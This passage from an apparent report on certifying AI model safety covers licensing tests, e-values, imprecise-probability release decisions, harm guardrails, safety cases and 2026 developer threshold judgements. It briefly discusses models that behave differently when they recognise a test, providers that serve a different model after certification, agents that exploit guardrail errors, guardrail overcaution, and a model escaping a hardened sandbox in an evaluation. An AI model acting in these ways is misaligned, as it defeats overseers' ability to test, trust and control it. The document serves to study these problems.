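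- It is lower semicontinuous, meaning that if distributions with values of at most τ approach a limit, the limit's value is also at most τ.

A threshold on one success rate qualifies. Let r be the share of trials without the dangerous act, and set the threshold τ at 99%. A mixture's r is a weighted average of the r values of its two parts, so it cannot be higher than both.

### Two limits at once

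The earlier rule with separate 1% limits on leaking passwords and deleting files fails the convexity condition. Suppose one model leaks passwords in 1.5% of trials and never deletes files, and another deletes files in 1.5% and never leaks passwords. Both are non-compliant. But if a provider sends each request to one of the two with equal probability, the combined system does each act in 0.75% of trials, which complies with both limits.

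As with the earlier single-trial bets, a licence that depends on one trial and is unprofitable for both non-compliant models is also unprofitable for their compliant mixture. The regulator must therefore either shut out a compliant provider or let in a non-compliant one. Singh and colleagues point out that checklists often have this problem. Failing any item makes a provider non-compliant, so the non-compliant set is a union of the sets that fail each item, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. Limits on accuracy for the worst-served group have the same problem.

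Singh and colleagues describe such mixing as a way to bypass regulation without improving the underlying models. That is fair if the regulator is concerned about total harm, because the mixture does something harmful in 1.5% of trials, as often as either model alone. That regulator should limit the combined rate, which is a convex rule. But if each limit reflects what a separate defence can handle, the mixture really does comply with both.

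How the provider mixes the models also matters. If it assigns each customer permanently to one model, half of the customers face a 1.5% leak rate, which the average hides. If it can recognise which requests risk a leak and send them to the model that never leaks, both rates might fall close to zero, a real improvement using the same two models.

Longer tests can also get around the impossibility. In the theorem, the licence depends on one draw from the evidence distribution, but Zhang, Ramdas and Wang (2023) note in *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses* that one data point can stand for a whole batch of observations. In 10,000 independent trials, the leaking model produces about 150 leaks and no deletions, while the random mixture produces about 75 of each. Suppose a licence pays 20 times the fee if the record contains at most 83 leaks and at most 83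 deletions. A model that commits either act at a rate of 1% or more passes less than 5% of the time, so its provider expects a loss. The mixture passes about 70% of the time, so its provider expects a payout of about 14 times the fee.

This works only if the trials are independent. A provider could instead toss one coin before the test and use the chosen model throughout. Averaged over many tests, its rate is again 0.75% for each act. But its records are now an even mixture of the two models' records, so a licence can be profitable for this provider only if it is also profitable for at least one of the models. Excluding the provider seems right in this case, because either model would break one of the limits.

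A regulator who cannot rely on long, independent records can treat the whole convex hull of the non-compliant set, meaning the set and all its mixtures, as non-compliant. In this example, the hull contains every model that does one or both acts in at least 1% of trials. This stricter rule excludes every model the regulator wanted to exclude, but it also excludes a model that does each act in 0.5% of trials and never does both in the same trial. With ten acts that never coincide, a compliant model's rates would have to add up to less than 1%, an average of less than 0.1% per act.

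### Three experiments

Singh and colleagues first simulated a test with three possible results and three prohibited distributions. Each prohibited distribution gave two results a probability of 35% and the third 30%. A provider mixed the three distributions equally, which gave each result a probability of one third. A regulator they call "naive" compared this mixture with each prohibited distribution separately and granted a profitable licence. A second regulator prohibited every mixture of the three distributions (their convex hull), and the provider did not participate.

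They conclude that the naive regulator can be exploited, but this is true only if the regulator meant to ban mixtures of the three prohibited distributions. The rule as written banned only the distributions themselves, and the naive regulator enforced it. Its licence divides the probability of the record under the mixture by the record's largest probability under the three prohibited distributions, so a provider using any one of them still expects at most the fee.

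The second experiment used Waterbirds, an image dataset in which a model must tell land birds from waterbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well by looking at the background. Singh and colleagues compared an ordinarily trained model, which often relies on the background, with one trained to do well on its worst group of images. The non-compliant set consisted of mixtures of the ordinary model with random guessing. Singh and colleagues used 300 samples to find the closest non-compliant distribution. After that, the licence of the model trained for its worst group grew to the cap of 250, while the ordinary model's never recovered the fee of 15. Images such as waterbirds on land accounted for most of the difference.

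This shows that the method can work when the regulator knows what a bad model looks like, because here the regulator built the non-compliant set from the ordinary model itself. A model that relied on backgrounds in some other way might fall outside that set and count as compliant.

In the third experiment, the regulator limited the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions to 0.6. This limit is not convex, because mixing a model biased towards one group with a model biased towards the other can produce a model with no gap. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the gap with the share of cross-group pairs whose two members receive different predictions. That share is an average, which makes the rule convex, and it is never smaller than the gap. Non-compliant providers stayed out, as did compliant ones with a gap of 0.5. Providers began to enter at a gap of 0.45.

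The downside could be much greater with a stricter limit. A model that independently gives positive predictions to half of each group has no gap, but half of the pairs receive different predictions, so the substitute rule would exclude it at a limit of 0.1.

### What providers know and want

The deterrent works only on providers who know their models are non-compliant. A provider who wrongly believes its model is safe will pay the fee and take the test. The regulator still has some protection, because a non-compliant provider has at most a C/R chance of earning the full cap, whatever it believes.

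To deter bluffing, the regulator must also know how much a pass is worth to the developer. Bates and colleagues consider a rule that requires two successful trials, which a placebo would pass 0.0625% of the time. If the trials cost $50 million, they estimate that the rule deters bluffing for a drug worth $10 billion but not for one worth $100 billion. An AI developer might value a pass for more than the sales it permits, for example because it could release a model before a rival does. The regulator would then have to raise the fee or lengthen the test. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanisms may raise the cost of entry and favour large incumbents.

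Providers may also dislike risk. Bates and colleagues prove that risk-averse providers with non-compliant products still stay out, but some with compliant products may as well. In the running example, a provider with a true rate of 0.99% has a 0.69% chance of winning 152 times the fee. The expected payout is 5% more than the fee, but few companies would take a bet they lose more than 99% of the time. A provider that likes risk, perhaps because it will go bankrupt without a pass, might enter with an unsafe model.

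A regulator cannot learn a model's success rate from the licence its provider chooses when offered a simple menu. Suppose each licence pays the fee times the score of a bet on some rate below 1%. Over 500 trials, a provider with a true rate of 0.5% expects 3.5 times the fee from betting on 0.5% and 12 times the fee from betting on zero. Every compliant provider that maximises expected earnings will therefore claim a rate of zero. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, finds the same incentive to exaggerate when the evidence follows a bell curve, and constructs menus for that case in which honest reporting earns the provider the most on average.

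### A model that changes after the test

All these results assume that the provider's choices do not affect how the test evidence is drawn. Ramdas assumes a verifiable experiment and calls strategic manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle". A provider who can submit a safe model and then serve an unsafe one gets the safe model's licence, however well the regulator designed the menu. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test causes the same problem, even if the provider is honest.

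Customers currently have little protection against such changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reviews the terms of six language model providers and finds no contract guaranteeing that a specific model will stay the same. Four of the providers offer fixed versions in their documentation, but they can change the documentation at any time.

One response is to keep testing the model during use and make payment depend on the results. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies providers who can secretly send requests to a cheaper model. Paying for each completed task may not prevent this. In data the paper cites, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus cost more than three times as much to run. If the customer leaves after the first success, the provider receives one payment either way and earns more by using Sonnet.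 Velasevic and colleagues prove that, among contracts that prevent this substitution no matter when the customer leaves, the one with the smallest maximum payment pays in proportion to a likelihood ratio between the two ways of routing requests.

That approach works for quality, which a customer can check on ordinary tasks. Dangerous acts are harder to monitor because they may almost never occur in ordinary use. A regulator would have to keep inserting test requests that the provider cannot distinguish from real ones, or verify directly that the model in use is the one that passed.

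## From evidence to a release decision

A developer cannot decide whether to release a model from a 95% bound, an interval of probabilities or a score of 56 alone, because the decision also depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that releasing a model earns $100 million if its success rate is below the 1% threshold and loses $2.9 billion otherwise, while withholding it earns nothing. This is a simplification, since real damage would rise with the rate instead of jumping at 1%.

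### From losses to an error rate

A regulator who does not want to use a prior can limit the expected loss from any unsafe model that a developer submits. If the limit is $50 million, the false-certification rate may be at most 50/2,900, or 1.7%. A clean record over 500 trials meets this requirement with a p-value of 0.66%, but a record with one success does not, because its p-value is 4.0%. If the regulator uses e-values instead, the e-value must be at least 2,900/50, or 58. For the clean record, the bet on a rate of zero gives an e-value of 152, which is high enough, while the bet on a rate of 0.2% gives 56, which is slightly too low.

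Strict rules also have a cost. If the regulator requires no successes, a model with a rate of 0.1% fails 39% of the time, and its developer forgoes $39 million on average. Allowing one success cuts that average to $9 million, but raises the expected loss from a model with a rate of exactly 1% from $19 million to $115 million. The usual 5% error rate is a convention that isn't based on these amounts.

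### Acting on an interval

An evaluator with a single probability can compare expected gains directly. With these stakes, releasing has a higher expected gain than withholding if the probability of "below 1%" is above 96.7%. An evaluator who reports a range from 96% to 99.99% can't decide this way, because withholding is better under one prior and releasing is better under the other.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for this situation. Three of them work as follows:

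- Worst-case expected value (also called Γ-maximin) picks the option whose lowest expected gain over the credal set is highest.
- Maximality rejects an option if some other single option has a higher expected gain under every distribution in the set.
- Interval dominance rejects an option only if its highest expected gain is below the lowest expected gain of some other option.

Developers usually have options besides full release and withholding. The table adds release to vetted users and a small pilot, with invented gains in millions of dollars. The last column uses the imprecise beta model with s = 2, which gives a probability between 96.1% and 100% for "below 1%" after a clean record.

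| Option | Gain if below 1% | Gain if 1% or above | Expected gain after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −2,900 | −18.3 to 100 |
| Vetted users | 40 | −360 | 24.2 to 40 |
| Small pilot | 25 | −75 | 21.1 to 25 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case rule selects release to vetted users. Maximality rules out withholding and the pilot but leaves both full release and release to vetted users, since full release is better only if the chance of an unsafe model is below 2.3%. Interval dominance also leaves the pilot, because the pilot's best figure (25) is above the worst figure for vetted users (24.2). But those figures come from different distributions, and under every distribution in the set, release to vetted users has a higher expected gain than the pilot. Troffaes notes that interval dominance generally leaves more options than maximality, and arguably too many.

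The choice of s can matter more than the choice of rule.

| Record and prior strength | Worst-case choice | Options that maximality leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500, s = 1 | Full release | Full release |
| 0 of 500, s = 2 | Vetted users | Full release, vetted users |
| 0 of 500, s = 5 | Withhold | All four |
| 1 of 500, s = 2 | Small pilot | Full release, vetted users, small pilot |

The worst-case rule nearly always gives an answer, even to someone who knows nothing, and this can hide how little the evidence contributed. It can also pick an option that isn't best under any distribution in the set. In Troffaes's example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and the rule picks a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens. Yet for every probability in that range, some other bet has a higher expected payoff. A rule called E-admissibility avoids this by keeping only options that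 are best under at least one distribution in the set.

Maximality has the opposite weakness, since it may leave the developer without a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jon Williamson's objection that imprecise probabilities lead to paralysis, and replies that they are meant to represent options that cannot be compared. But a company with a launch date still has to decide. An open choice is often a reason to test more. With s = 2, another 64 clean trials would make full release better than release to vetted users under every distribution in the set. If more testing is impossible, the developer needs a default that it chose before seeing the record.

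Troffaes also assumes that the decision does not affect the uncertain quantity. A success rate under a fixed test procedure meets this assumption, but the success rate of real attackers may not, because a full release gives many more people a reason to look for better elicitation methods.

### Bounding harm with cautious theories

After release, a developer can still check each action a model proposes and block those that are too risky. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how such a guardrail could bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. Here, a theory assigns probabilities to the observations and to harm from each action.

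Bengio and colleagues estimate the probability of harm using a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. They do this because the Bayesian average of the harm probability over all theories, weighted by their posteriors, can be far too low if the true theory has a small posterior. When observations are independent draws from one distribution, they pick the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. They prove that, after enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability under this theory. The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough.

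Their other result drops the assumption of independent draws and holds at every point in time.

1. The true theory's posterior can fall through bad luck. But the probability that it ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. The reasoning is the same as for Ville's inequality.
2. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
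3. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the kept set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. With that same probability, the highest harm probability among the kept theories is an upper bound on the true one, for every action.

Suppose three theories have posteriors of 90%, 9% and 1%, and an action has a 0.1%, 2% and 50% chance of causing harm under them, respectively. The posterior-weighted average chance of harm is about 0.8%. If each theory had a prior of one third and δ is 5%, α can be 1.6%. The guardrail then drops the third theory, and the bound on the chance of harm is 2%. But if the guarantee has to cover a true theory with a prior of 10%, α must be below 0.5%, so the third theory stays and the bound is 50%.

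The guarantee therefore depends on the prior weight of the true theory, which nobody knows, and requires the true theory to be on the list. This approach has an advantage over averaging for the secret phrase that no test includes, because a theory that the phrase triggers harm may stay in the kept set and make the guardrail block the phrase. But someone could write a similar theory for every phrase, and a guardrail that kept them all would block everything. Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution among their open problems.

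Their experiment shows the same tension. An agent chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds, and a machine exploded if its reward was too high. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories of how the rewards worked. When α was near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little, while an α near 1 meant that the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. Values in between did about as well as simple averaging. Since each theory's prior was about 0.1%, the theorem gives no guarantee for α above that, and a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.005%.

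A real guardrail would also have to estimate the posteriors with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues ask how to correct for that network's errors and how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to exploit them. The scorer problem also arises again with harm, because the theory "harm occurred" and the theory "the system recorded harm" predict the same data until the recording fails. Data collected before then cannot distinguish the two theories.

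Later work by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offers a weaker guarantee. They propose training a predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior without rewarding it for the consequences of its predictions. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the chance of harm by more than a set amount. They prove that, under assumptions about training and the rarity of dangerous predictors, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm despite the guardrail. However, they measure harm by the posterior, not the truth, so the result doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data and doesn't help an evaluator who worries that 500 trials missed something. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

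### Confidence in a safety case

A release decision seldom rests on one test. Developers can combine several sources of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that a model cannot cause unacceptable cyber harm. The argument divides into two claims: that the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Each claim depends on further claims and evidence.

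Barrett and colleagues assigned probabilities to the seven components of a fragment of this argument and combined them using two methods from a framework called Assurance 2.0. The product method multiplies the confidence levels of the components. The sum-of-doubts method adds the probabilities that each component fails and subtracts the total from one. By either method, 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues expect such levels to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events, and harder still for a complete safety case.

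The five premises that link a clean record to a claim about capability show the same effect. Suppose an evaluator is 96% sure of the statistical premise and 90% sure of each of the other four (representative tasks, an accurate scorer, sufficient elicitation, and the same behaviour in tests as in use). The product of these five probabilities is 63%. Running enough further trials to raise the 96% to 99.9% would increase the product only to 66%.

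Multiplying is correct only if the doubts are independent. If one weakness, such as an inexperienced testing team, causes all of them, confidence in the whole argument could be as high as 90%. If the doubts never occur together, confidence is 56%, the same figure that adding the doubts gives. Adding them doesn't assume independence, so it always gives a safe lower limit on confidence.

The more dangerous mistake is to treat several arguments for the same claim as independent when they aren't. Barrett and colleagues suggest that having diverse arguments might raise confidence. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing and are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. But suppose both rely on the same elicitation method, which has a 5% chance of being inadequate and ruining both. Even if they are otherwise independent, both now fail 5.3% of the time, so multiplying the two 10% chances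 would understate the risk by a factor of about five.

A 95% confidence level is not the probability that a claim is true, so it cannot go into the product without a prior. For the other premises, Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds, but with language models in place of the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models trained on similar data may make the same errors. Barrett and colleagues also advise having outsiders search for flaws in the argument, which seems more valuable than any of the resulting numbers.

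### How developers have judged their thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have made several such decisions in 2026, and none of the determinations below comes with an error rate.

In February, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time. High means that a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all of the company's canary thresholds, which signal that the capability may be present. The evidence came from 16 attempts at each of a set of hacking challenges, three at each of 34 web vulnerabilities, and 16 at each of 15 simulated network attacks. OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient.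 The security firm Irregular also tested the model, which solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in the firm's hardest benchmark. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High label a conservative posture for deployment.

This policy resembles the worst-case rule, and it needs no limit on false certification because it certifies nothing. If OpenAI is wrong, it applies unnecessary safeguards. An error rate matters when the same tests support the opposite conclusion, that a model is below High. OpenAI had reached that conclusion about earlier models partly because they missed one or more of the thresholds. In the simulated attacks, a model fails a scenario if none of its 16 attempts succeeds, which leaves a 95% upper bound of 17% on its success rate. A success rate within that bound may still be useful to an attacker who can try a hundred times.

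The same system card rules out High capability in AI self-improvement using two tests, one of which has only 20 problems with a single attempt at each. Even a model that solved none of them would have a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound of 14% on its success rate. But OpenAI's biology tests include a cautious scoring rule that counts refusals as successes, so that refusals do not hide a capability.

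OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) applied the policy to the next level. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was "Critical". A model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. The announcement cites internal evaluations and expert assessments but gives no figures.

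By 1 September, OpenAI had positive evidence that Astra could develop exploits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a public benchmark of exploit development, and a further test on 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities because those in the benchmark might have been in the training data. Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system, using previously unknown flaws. Demonstrations like these can establish a capability with little statistical analysis, although a claim about "many" systems still generalises from a few.

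The claims about Astra's safety need statistics more. In simulated tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure, GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time and Astra never did. The upper bound on Astra's rate of attempts depends on the number of runs, which the announcement's text does not give. No attempts in 100 independent runs would give an upper bound of 3%, and none in 1,000 would give 0.3%.

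Anthropic faced the harder task of concluding that a model was below a threshold. A model crosses its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

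The human studies behind that judgement were small. Five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and experts found critical gaps in every plan. If the teams count as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a plan without such gaps is 45%. In another exercise, six teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models, designed a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three teams with one. Anthropic considers this its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability. It could also be luck, since teams without a specialist would take the top two places 20% of the time if the ranking were random.

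Anthropic's conclusion rests mostly on expert judgement about the model's weaknesses, such as poor open-ended ideation and poor recovery from critical errors. That may well be the best evidence available, but nobody knows how often such judgements are wrong. The same uncertainty applies to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic later placed below CB-2 by comparing it with Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic again judged that a new model, Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

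Neither the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) nor the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST in the United States sets a number of trials, a confidence level or a maximum rate of false certification. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, evaluations should be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible, and elicitation should match what realistic attackers could do. Signatories have to build a safety margin into their risk tiers, but may express risk estimates in numbers or in words. The Framework recommends measures of uncertainty alongside test results, and NIST's newer statistical guidance explains how to calculate them.

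### What a certificate would state

A certificate that others could check would need six entries. The table fills them in for 500 clean trials, using the scorer that caught 40 of 50 known successes.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | Average success rate below 1% on tasks drawn from a named distribution, under a dated definition of the capability |
| Procedure | Exact model version, prompts, tools and fine-tuning; 500 trials, a number fixed in advance; all earlier attempts at certification |
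| Scorer | What counts as a success, including cheating and refusals; catches at least 68% of successes |
| Assumptions | Independent trials; the same behaviour in tests as in use; a scorer that does as well on this model as on the known successes |
| Error rate | At most 10%: 5% for the trials and 5% for the scorer |
| Expiry | A date, or any change to the model, its tools or the definition |

The entry for the property needs a date because developers revise their definitions. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy introduced the current wording, which refers to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model might cross the threshold under one wording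 and not the other.

The model version matters for a similar reason. Anthropic's red-teaming and uplift trials used an earlier version of Mythos 5 without its usual refusals. Anthropic expects the final model to have broadly similar capabilities but did not compare the two directly. A certificate would have to list that expectation as an assumption.

An evaluator who used a credal set would report the set of priors and the lower probability it gives instead of the error rate. One who used an e-value would report the bet and the score. Readers could then check whether a different s or bet would have changed the decision.

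Expiry is the entry developers are most likely to leave out. With this scorer, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.87%, so better elicitation has to raise the rate by only 15% to reach the threshold. If better elicitation doubled success rates every year, a certificate that covered new methods would last about ten weeks.
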